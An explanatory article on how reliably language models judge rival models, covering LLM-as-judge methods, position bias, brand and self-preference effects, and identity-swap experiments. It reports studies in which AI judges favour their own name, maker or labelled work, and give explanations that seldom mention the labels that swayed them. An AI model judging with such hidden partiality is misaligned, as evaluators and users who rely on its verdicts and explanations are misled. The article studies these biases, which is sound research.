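# How Reliably Language Models Judge the Intelligence of Rival Models

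## How one language model judges another

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. New versions appear every few months, and buyers, researchers and ordinary users want to know which one is the most capable. Human experts can often judge that for a given task, but they are slow and expensive, so people use another language model instead. Some ask a chatbot to assess a competitor. Researchers and companies take a more systematic approach and have one model grade other models' written answers, often thousands at a time.

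One model, the judge, grades the work of another, the contestant. Capability, the part of a model's "intelligence" that anyone can check, is how well the model does on tasks, measured independently of the judge's opinion. Checking it requires ground truth, which is the known correct answer or, if there isn't one, the best available substitute, usually the opinion of human experts.

### The prompt and the three formats

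Any general-purpose chat model can act as a judge without special training if it receives a suitable prompt, the text that a user or program sends to it. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) define a judge as one model plus one prompt. They tested 37 models with five types of prompt and found that the best type depended heavily on the model. A verdict attributed to GPT-4o therefore reflects the instructions it was given as well as the model itself.

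The instructions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote are typical. The prompt asks the model to "act as an impartial judge" and lists the qualities to weigh, among them helpfulness, accuracy and depth. It asks for a short explanation first and then a verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can read it off. It also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. (As will become clear, telling a judge to ignore something does not always work.)

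In the simplest format, the judge sees a question and one answer, and returns a score. Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) defines each score more specifically, for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On its scale for clinical correctness, an answer gets 1 if it has no meaningful errors, 0.5 if it makes a questionable recommendation, and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong.

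The second format is pairwise comparison, where the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a man buys five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45. Assistant A gave the total as 115 dollars and Assistant B as 295. GPT-4, the judge, declared B correct. The right total is 280, which GPT-4 found when it was given the question on its own. When it judged the two answers, it calculated the three subtotals correctly but added them up to 295, the same wrong total as B's.

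A judge can also rank a whole list. It receives, say, five answers labeled A to E and returns an order such as C, A, E, B, D. Evaluators can also build a ranking from the other formats, by averaging scores or by comparing every pair of contestants and counting wins. Comparing every pair takes many judgments, because *n* contestants make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six models need 15 comparisons per question and twenty need 190. Scoring takes only one judgment per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

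### What a judge has to go on

Judging tasks differ in the information the judge has about a rival, as well as in the kind of answer it must return. If a user asks "Is Gemini better at mathematics than ChatGPT?", the judge has only the products' names, so it must rely on their reputation in its training text or in web search results.

Answers are better evidence because the judge can inspect them, and a conversation can be better evidence than a single answer. Zheng and colleagues asked two small models of the time, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. Both answered correctly that the money supply increases, so a judge who saw only that exchange would have had little reason to prefer either. The models were then asked how this affects the user's daily life. Vicuna wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs, while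 LLaMA repeated three times, in slightly different words, that the money supply would increase.

Even a perfect verdict on one answer doesn't establish how capable a model is, because performance varies with the question. In the same tests, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of its comparisons on humanities questions and 18.0% on mathematics. A model may also answer the same question differently each time, and the judge may be wrong about any of those answers. Averaging over many answers helps reduce this noise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of behavioural traits, not ability. For how guarded a reply sounded, the correlation between human and model ratings was 0.60 on single replies and 0.78 on the averages for the 25 models.

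Averaging a judge's marks does not help if they reflect something other than capability. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model further on only about 3,000 conversations. Its average mark from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with known answers, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Some of the gain in marks was surely real, since the original model had not been trained to hold a conversation and the new one was more useful to talk to. But its knowledge had barely improved, so the marks would have been a very misleading measure of it.

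### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it sees the same material, and valid if its verdicts agree with ground truth. A judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly reliable, but if the answers are in random order, it is right only half the time.

A language model can judge consistently and still be biased and often wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges across some 541,000 judgments. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. However, it favoured the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers with objectively correct verdicts, it chose correctly on about 65% of items. The best judge in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose correctly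 on 96%.

The stronger models of 2026 are mostly consistent judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave five of them the same pairs of answers twice, and the judges repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts. This consistency is of limited value because an evaluator can already reduce random errors by asking several times and taking the majority verdict, which does not remove a systematic bias.

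Agreement between judges does not show that they are right, since they may share a mistake. When they disagree, someone has to find out which is right. In the dental study, five judges looked for invented facts in the same 200 answers by one coaching model. One judge flagged 4.5% of the answers and another, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged 39%. No dental expert had graded the answers, so DeShong and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol was catching errors that the others missed or raising false alarms.

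### Two measures of correlation

When verdicts are scores, evaluators usually report the scores' agreement with ground truth as a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect falling line. Spearman correlation does the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so only the order counts.

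Suppose four contestants score 40, 50, 60 and 90 on an exam, and a judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The judge's order is exactly right, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is slightly lower, about 0.96, because the judge's marks do not reflect how far ahead the top contestant is. If the judge swaps the top two and gives 6, 7, 9 and 8, Spearman falls to 0.8 and Pearson to about 0.6. A single swap can move both numbers a lot when a study ranks only a handful of models.

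Neither consistency nor correlation with human scores shows whether a judge is too generous to everyone. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and a small model, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. The model scored each answer three times and gave identical scores in 97.3% of cases. But its Pearson correlation with the average human score was only 0.275, its Spearman correlation was 0.258, and its scores were about 23 points too high on average. The people agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings cannot explain the gap. This was a weak judge scoring a very weak model. Stronger judges do better, but any judge can be consistent without agreeing with people.

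### Places and names

A position effect is a change in verdict caused by the order in which the judge sees the work. In a demanding test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and the first version of Claude in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first. In one comparison of answers about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 praised whichever answer came first as more detailed.

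How much the order of the answers still affects verdicts in 2026 depends on the task. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of the answers to 439 user questions and subtracted the verdict changes that also occur when a judge gets the same prompt again. After this correction, the swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five 2026 judges, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. They conclude that the effect has almost disappeared from current judges. That seems right for everyday questions but too optimistic for hard ones. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave models pairs of research designs, one sound and one with a planted flaw, and the models often picked the sound design in only one of the two orders. When the more capable models did pick it, they had identified the flaw in over 86% of these cases, so the order affected their verdicts even though they could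 usually spot the flaw.

The direction of the effect varies too. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on pairs of summaries depended on their order. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these cases, and whichever came first in one. Norman and colleagues had found that the same model showed little preference for either position when judging chat answers. Order also matters in arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reversed which party in a legal case spoke first and found that eight of its judges showed a significant preference for one position.

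The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if it picks the same answer both times. Verdicts that flip with the order are less reliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the correct verdict on 60–69% of the pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of those where it did, which is no better than chance. But turning every flip into a tie also discards verdicts that were right in one order. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the remedy lowered judges' accuracy by between 4 and 13 percentage points on a test where one answer was unambiguously better.

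Telling a judge which model produced the work, truly or falsely, can also affect its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues, for example, attached the name GPT-5.6 to the worse of two answers and Llama-2-7B, a much older and smaller model, to the better one. Blind judging hides the names. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues built for human voters, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply before learning which models they were. Researchers can also use blind human raters to check a model judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored work without knowing which model had helped to make it, and the judge's Spearman correlation with them was 0.575 for image generation but only 0.156 for inventing acronyms. A blind judge can still see how the work is written, so it may respond to length, formatting, or a style like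 its own.

### From MT-Bench to 2026

Researchers had occasionally used models as judges before Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of the practice in June 2023. Their test, MT-Bench, consists of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, each with a follow-up. Six models answered the questions, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. When ties were included, and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

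This result did much to establish the method, but it measured agreement with raters' preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where judges must pick the correct answer. GPT-4's agreement with people also fell from nearly 100% when one model was far better than the other to about 70% when the two were close, which is when people most want a verdict.

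Zheng and colleagues also suspected that judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than the human raters did, and Claude gave its own a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some other models. The researchers left the question open because they had little data and no good way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Researchers still disagree about how to measure this self-preference.

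The practice still spread quickly. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed scores from GPT-4 next to the results of 42,000 human votes. By 2026, Norman and colleagues called model judges the dominant way to evaluate language models and pointed to hundreds of documented commercial deployments, though that count gives little indication of what share of companies use them. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) add in *BIASSCOPE* that researchers use model judges to build benchmarks and select training data, so a judge's preferences can influence the next generation of models. Low cost is a large part of the appeal. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, a thousand pairwise verdicts from a 2026 model cost between about 30 cents and 7 dollars.

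## Asking a chatbot what it thinks of its rivals

Unlike the judges in MT-Bench, which had answers to read, a chatbot asked which AI is the smartest gets only names. In 2026, for the Tom's Guide article *I asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity what they really think*, Elton Jones asked each of the four assistants for its "honest, unfiltered opinion" of the other three.

The answers were polite and rather similar. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all praised Claude's writing, and two of them described it as overly cautious or wordy. Gemini and Perplexity presented ChatGPT as the best all-rounder. Claude's answer differed mainly in opening with a warning that its maker, Anthropic, competes with the others, that it had never used their products, and that its views were inferences from public information. Jones praised the assistants' honesty and called their answers a guide to which tasks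 to give each one.

Jones's trial did not test whether the descriptions were true. The assistants' agreement does not show that they were, since the assistants may have learned from the same reviews. The prompt also covered only rivals, so the trial could not show whether each assistant would put itself first.

### A preference for its own name

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested for such a preference with a word-association task. The model receives two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of eight positive words, including "love", "smart" and "success", and eight negative words, including "war", "dumb" and "failure". It must write one of the two names after each word. Its score is the percentage of answers that favour itself, which means writing its own name after a positive word or the rival's name after a negative one. A score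 of 50% means no preference.

The researchers first ran the task on the public websites of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, 80 times for each pairing. The average scores ranged from 87% to 98%. They also reported Cohen's *d*, an effect size that here is the average's distance from 50% divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Claude's average against GPT was 97% and its standard deviation about 9 points, so *d* was a little over 5. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The averages are easier to interpret than *d*, which is inflated because a model's answers vary much less from run to run than people's answers vary from person to person.

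The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, the connection that other programs use, and the preference vanished. The average was 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. But the standard deviations were 46 and 48 points, close to the maximum possible, so in most runs GPT-4o must have given nearly all the good words to one name, and which name it favoured varied from run to run.

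The likely explanation was that the API version had not been given a name. On the website, hidden instructions called a system prompt apparently begin by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The researchers therefore added one line to the API's system prompt, giving the model either its true name or the rival's. They used the same method to test preferences between the models' makers and between their chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The table shows the average share of words that favoured the first name in each pair.

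| Model | Pair | Under its own name | Under the rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
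| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Amodei | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

### What the identity swap shows

The two columns come from the same models doing the same task. Only the line about identity changed, so that line must have caused the difference. If GPT-4o favoured GPT because its training text praised GPT more, or because GPT was better, it should have done so whichever name it was given.

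Further tests ruled out some other explanations. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name is not enough. The effect also appeared when the researchers told the models that they were "Kingo", a product that does not exist, so the models could not have learned praise for it from their training text. Models from four more families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral) showed the same pattern, though a false name sometimes only weakened the preference.

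The results for chief executives show that a model's assigned identity is not the only influence on its preferences. Gemini favoured Pichai almost regardless of its assigned name, and GPT-4o preferred Pichai to Altman even under its own name. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the better-known executives benefit from their fame.

They also argue that the models are not just playing the part of ChatGPT or Gemini, because adding an instruction to be neutral barely changed the results. This is fairly weak evidence, since models often fail to follow such instructions. A better argument is that models without any assigned name still linked words like "me" with good words. The distinction matters little for a user, because in either case whoever writes the system prompt can change which company the model prefers.

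A forced choice about words like "peace" is also a long way from an assessment of capability. The researchers therefore asked for ratings in three made-up business decisions, about a job candidate who praised one of the models, a security product and a medical chatbot. Under its own name, GPT-4o gave the chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 out of 7 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. Under Gemini's name, the ratings were 4.57 and 5.12. The assigned identity won significantly higher ratings in 20 of 24 such comparisons, but most of the differences were below a quarter of a point. Gemini, under its own name, even rated a Claude-powered chatbot as slightly safer than a Gemini-powered one. So the preference is much milder when the model has something to assess besides a name. (A name attached to an actual answer raises a separate problem.)

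### Where an opinion about a rival comes from

Training text is the most obvious source of a chatbot's opinions about its rivals. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written each of 1,000 texts of about 500 words. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 97.7% of the guesses. Only about 10% of the guesses were correct, no better than chance. In their written reasoning, the models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and associated good writing with them. They also drew conclusions from product names, for example assuming that a "flash" model trades depth for speed. Bai and colleagues could not trace these associations to particular training data, but it is hard to see where else a model would have learned such a ranking.

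Reputation matters most when the model has little other information. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested product recommendations and found that models almost always chose well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical. When the products differed in quality, those differences explained 82% of the variation in the recommendations. Asking a chatbot which AI is smartest, without showing it any of their work, is closer to the case where the products were identical.

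The maker's instructions are a second source. They can give the model its name, as the ChatGPT system prompt apparently does, and could tell it how to discuss competitors. Users normally can't see them. Other companies can write system prompts too, so an assistant with an unfamiliar name may run on GPT or Gemini. The Kingo results suggest that such an assistant could favour the name it was given over the name of the underlying model.

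If the chatbot can search the web, it may also find current rankings and reviews, which give it better evidence but do not remove the influence of reputation. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that chatbots with web search ranked the same page lower under an invented brand than under its real one. A search can also return marketing, because companies rewrite their pages to make chatbots more likely to select them, although such rewriting did not close the ranking gap in this study.

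### Why these opinions go stale

Without web search, a model's knowledge stops around its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. *Re-Search* (November 2026) lists a cutoff of August 2025 for GPT-5.4, July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 2025 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. The researchers also used GPT-6 Astra, which did not exist when GPT-5.4's training data ended, so GPT-5.4 can't have an informed opinion of it without looking it up.

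Even on the day of its release, a model has learned little about its newest competitors and nothing from reviews of itself. In the authorship test, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as a possible author, saying that model "isn't released yet". Older models also have the advantage that people have had longer to write about them.

The cutoff is only approximate. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), makers define it differently, and data they collect later can add some newer information. A user may not notice the gap, since models can mix outdated facts into an answer without any sign of doubt. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a model giving health advice based on old, less protective thresholds. An outdated claim that one chatbot is weak at mathematics would be just as hard to spot.

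### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models get their own identity wrong. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each, nine named the right family every time. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered that it was Claude in half of the runs. An early study, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese.

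More demanding questions produce more errors. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named another developer as their maker, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the question inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and followed up when a model avoided it. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate can fall sharply in a newer version, as it did from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6. The researchers designed the prompts to cause mistakes, so these figures do not show how often the models would fail a plain question.

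One likely cause is that developers train models on text from other companies' models, sometimes deliberately. Such errors make vendor bias harder to predict. If the preference follows the identity a model has adopted, as the swap experiments suggest, a model that identifies itself as Claude may favour Anthropic even if another company made it.

### Can a reputation be accurate?

A chatbot that judges its rivals by reputation may still rank them correctly, because much of what people write about models repeats public benchmarks. This seems plausible when the differences between models are large. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a model could pass hard exam questions to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or two Qwen models. Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose GPT-5 in 73% of cases, even though the instructions asked for low cost and two of the options came from its own maker. GPT-5, given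 the same options, picked itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time, which could reflect self-preference or a correct judgment that the Qwen models were weaker.

Reputation is a poorer guide to which model is best for a particular task. In *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025), a language model choosing among image-analysis models tended to choose popular ones when it was given their number of "likes". Without those counts, it relied on prior assumptions that did not reliably match the models' performance.

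*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models. Each of 11 models could hand parts of a task to any of the other ten. The researchers had already measured which models did best at seven skills, such as numerical computation, so they could check how often a model chose the best peer for the skill it needed. Models given only their peers' names did so 14.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random choice. The figure fell to 7.5% when models were given descriptions that one person had compiled from makers' documents and public leaderboards. It rose to 29.5% when they could look up statistics from the researchers' own measurements.

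This is the most direct evidence against relying on reputation, but it has weaknesses. Each percentage comes from only 122 to 339 choices, and some of the skill measurements rested on only a dozen or so tasks, so a "wrong" choice may have been nearly as good as the "right" one. Better choices also did not improve the final results, partly because the models rarely delegated. The poor result for public information may reflect how that one person wrote the descriptions more than the usefulness of benchmarks in general.

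The same experiment provides more recent data on vendor bias. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as expected by chance, though this is based on only 52 choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose Google's models less often than expected by chance, and Anthropic's models showed no clear preference. So the near-universal preference in the word task does not carry over to every model's practical decisions.

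### What the chatbot adds to the benchmarks

Let *C* be a model's capability, *B* its public benchmark results and *O* a chatbot's opinion of it. Suppose that *O* depends only on *B* and on things unrelated to capability, such as the name in the chatbot's system prompt. Then P(*C* | *B*, *O*) = P(*C* | *B*). In words, someone who has already seen the benchmarks learns nothing more about capability from the opinion. Asking four chatbots and counting their votes would not change this, since all four would be repeating the same results. (Models that discuss a question before they vote also influence one another.)

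The best objection is that training text includes both benchmark results and many users' accounts of what a product did well or badly, and a summary of those accounts could be useful. The complaint that Claude is too cautious, for example, may reflect real experiences that a benchmark score would miss. But the chatbot's answer rarely includes how many people made the complaint or which version they used, so a user can't tell whether it still applies.

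A chatbot with web search can also find recent tests, explain them and pick out those that match the user's needs. The evidence still comes from the tests, and a short answer can easily leave out how uncertain their results are. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that models ranked close together on public leaderboards often can't be separated once the uncertainty is taken into account. A chatbot that turns such a ranking into "X is smarter than Y" claims more than the data support. In the Tom's Guide trial, Claude advised checking recent independent benchmarks or trying the products on the tasks you care about, which was more useful than any of the four character sketches.

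## The same work under a different author's name

A rival's name can sway a judge even when the judge can read the rival's work. Researchers measure this effect by showing a judge the same text several times and changing only the stated author.

### Thirty blog posts and three brand names

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) tried this with ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. Each model wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three models then judged all 30 posts, including their own. They voted for the best of the three posts on each title and scored every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The researchers converted these scores to percentages.

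The judges voted under four conditions: no names, the true names and two sets of false names. In the first false set, ChatGPT's posts carried the name Gemini, Gemini's carried the name Claude and Claude's carried the name ChatGPT. In the second, ChatGPT's posts carried the name Claude, Gemini's carried the name ChatGPT and Claude's carried the name Gemini. The table shows the percentage of each judge's votes that went to its own posts. Random voting would give 33%.

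| Judge | No name | Its own name | A false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% as Gemini |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% as Claude |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 54% as ChatGPT, 18% as Gemini |

Every judge, including Gemini, gave these posts fewer votes under Gemini's name and more under Claude's. When the judges saw the true names, all three gave Claude's posts between 54% and 60% of their votes, while Claude gave Gemini's posts none and ChatGPT gave them about 1%. Some of that was probably due to quality, since Claude and ChatGPT had given Gemini's posts only 7–12% of their votes when no names were shown. But quality can't explain why the same posts did so much better or worse under another name.

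Across all conditions, Saraf and colleagues report swings of up to 50 percentage points in votes and up to 12 in marks. They also write that judges shown false names favoured whatever they believed to be their own work, but the table contains an exception. Claude still gave 54% of its votes to the posts it had written when those posts carried ChatGPT's name and Gemini's posts carried Claude's.

### Why votes moved more than marks

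A vote records which post came first but not by how much, so a small change in the judge's impression can change the winner. As an invented example, suppose the difference between a judge's impressions of posts A and B, on the ten-point scale, is normally distributed across many titles, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a mark. Each post then wins half the votes. If a well-regarded name adds half a mark to A, its chance of winning becomes Φ(0.5/0.5) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A shift of 5 percentage points in marks therefore produces a shift of 34 points in votes. The blog posts were close enough in quality for something like this to happen. Their conciseness marks, for example, all lay between 81% and 86%.

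Votes are also relative, whereas a post's coherence score doesn't have to fall when a competitor's rises. Whenever Claude's posts appeared as Gemini's, ChatGPT's posts appeared as Claude's, so Claude's posts lost votes because of their own label and probably because of their rival's too.

Scoring each quality separately also directs the judge to particular features of the text, some of which are easy to check. Conciseness scores, which a judge can base on a post's length, hardly changed in the experiment. Informativeness scores changed most, by 8 to 10 points when a post was falsely labelled with the judge's own name. Picking an overall "best" leaves the judge even more freedom, because it must also decide which qualities matter.

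Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found a similar difference between tasks. Six older models, acting as judges, chose the better of two fixed answers, one labelled as written by a human and the other by a language model. The researchers then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed four judges' rate of picking the first answer by 6 or 7 percentage points. On creative writing, where there is no correct answer, the same four shifted by 7 to 25 points, and another judge, Gemma-3-27B, by 45. The judges had to explain each choice, but none mentioned these labels in more than about 2% of its explanations, so reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to check for this bias.

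Comparing 12 points with 50 still understates how vulnerable the marks were, because judges rarely use the whole scale. With true names showing, informativeness marks ranged from the low 60s for Gemini to the high 80s for Claude, so a 12-point shift covers a good part of the range between the models.

### Reputation or self-preference?

The experiment had only ten titles and three judges, and Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests. They also don't state how many times each judge voted, though a figure like 45.3% can't come from one vote on each of ten titles. The large swings are probably real, but the exact percentages could easily change with other posts.

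A bigger difficulty is that real brand names mix two effects. A name's reputation can help or hurt it with any judge, and the name may get an extra advantage if it is the judge's own. When Claude judges a post labelled Claude, both effects apply, and the result can't separate them. The other judges also favoured the name Claude, which suggests that its reputation helped. Gemini voted against its own name, so any self-preference it had was too weak to make up for a poor reputation. A judge may also have failed to connect the name on the post with itself. Lehr and colleagues had found that GPT-4o favoured its own name only if it had been told its name in the prompt.

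When a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, it can reasonably consider who wrote it, because a stronger model's answer is more likely to be right. But an evaluator who wants to find out which model is stronger learns little from scores that already reflect the judge's belief about which one is. A model with a strong reputation also benefits from its name even when its work is bad.

Newer judges may also be less sensitive to brand names, at least on factual work. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026), a pilot with 58 questions, found that revealing the real names changed marks little on factual questions but more on some political ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models ranking medical answers favoured their own slightly less when the true names were visible. Neither result contradicts the blog experiment,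 where the largest changes came from false names and the task was a matter of taste.

### Judging choices instead of prose

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used no brand names and had models select sentences instead of writing a story. Each model received 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style, and picked the 20 it considered most useful for writing a single story. Ten models from nine developers each did this 30 times, producing 300 sets, which the same ten models then judged.

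All the sentences came from the same pool, so a judge could not recognise its own wording or formatting. The models' selections still differed. A simple program that compared each set with the five most similar ones identified the model behind it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although a judge might not be able to detect these differences.

In the first experiment the judging was blind. Each judge scored every set three times, from 1 to 7, on four qualities: originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another ("dimensionality") and whether there was a story worth telling ("tellability"). Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, averaging 4.88 for its own sets and 3.79 for the others. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best, so its high scores for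 itself may have been fair. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own sets significantly lower than other models' sets.

To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers fitted this model to the scores:

score = β₀ + β_S × self + judge + selector + set

Here "self" is 1 when a judge scores its own set and 0 otherwise. The last three terms adjust for how generous the judge is, how good the sets by the model being judged usually are, and how good the particular set is. β_S is the advantage a judge's own work still has after these adjustments. With all ten judges, it was 0.18 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

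Leaving those two out was reasonable because they barely distinguished good sets from bad ones. On every quality, at least 81% of their marks were one of two neighbouring scores. A judge like that will seem to favour its own work whenever other judges mark that work down. Chae and colleagues also checked the result with all ten judges, letting the self-preference differ from judge to judge. The average stayed at 0.18, but its confidence interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the differences between judges were large. The blind test therefore found no reliable self-preference shared by the judges, though individual judges may still have had one. How far this applies to ordinary written answers is part of a wider dispute.

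### "Your own selection"

The second experiment added labels. For each judge, the researchers paired its own sets with sets from other models that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. The overall averages in a pair had to be within 0.25 points of each other, and the scores for each quality within 1 point. The researchers chose the 40 closest pairs for each judge, 400 in total.

The judge then scored each set on its own, not against its partner. The prompt described the set either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and every set appeared under both descriptions. Crossing the two labels with the two actual sources gives four combinations, and with three repeats the judges made 4,800 evaluations. These were the average scores:

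| Who really made the set | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

A second statistical model puts numbers on the pattern:

score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual + β_LA × (label × actual) + judge + set

"Label" is 1 if the prompt calls the set the judge's own, and "actual" is 1 if it really is. The estimates were 0.43 for β_L, 0.02 for β_A and −0.01 for β_LA, and only β_L differed significantly from zero. Falsely labeling another model's set "your own" raises its score from 4.48 to 4.91. The near-zero β_A mostly confirms that the matching worked, since the researchers had chosen pairs that the judge already scored alike. The near-zero β_LA means that the label raised the score by about as much when it was false as when it was true.

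The blog experiment could not show this because a judge might have responded to a brand's reputation, its own name or familiar writing, and the labels on all three posts changed together. Here no brand appears, the sentences have no author's style, and each score is for a single set. The judge does not need to know its own name to understand "your own". All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled "your own". Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the largest gaps, about 0.64 points, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had voted against posts carrying its own brand name in the blog experiment. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast fits the idea that a brand's poor reputation can hide a model's preference for itself.

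Chae and colleagues also compared the labelled scores with the blind ones, to see whether judges raised the scores of sets labelled as their own or lowered those of sets labelled as another model's. Six judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, GPT-5.5 did only the second, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels. This breakdown is less certain than the overall gap, because the labelled prompts opened with a sentence that the blind prompt lacked, and that sentence could have shifted scores whatever author it named.

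Unlike "your own selection", the label "another language model" also explicitly identifies the set as AI work. Part of the 0.43 could therefore be a penalty for AI work in general. A third label, such as "a human writer", would have helped to test this.

### Does it carry over to written work?

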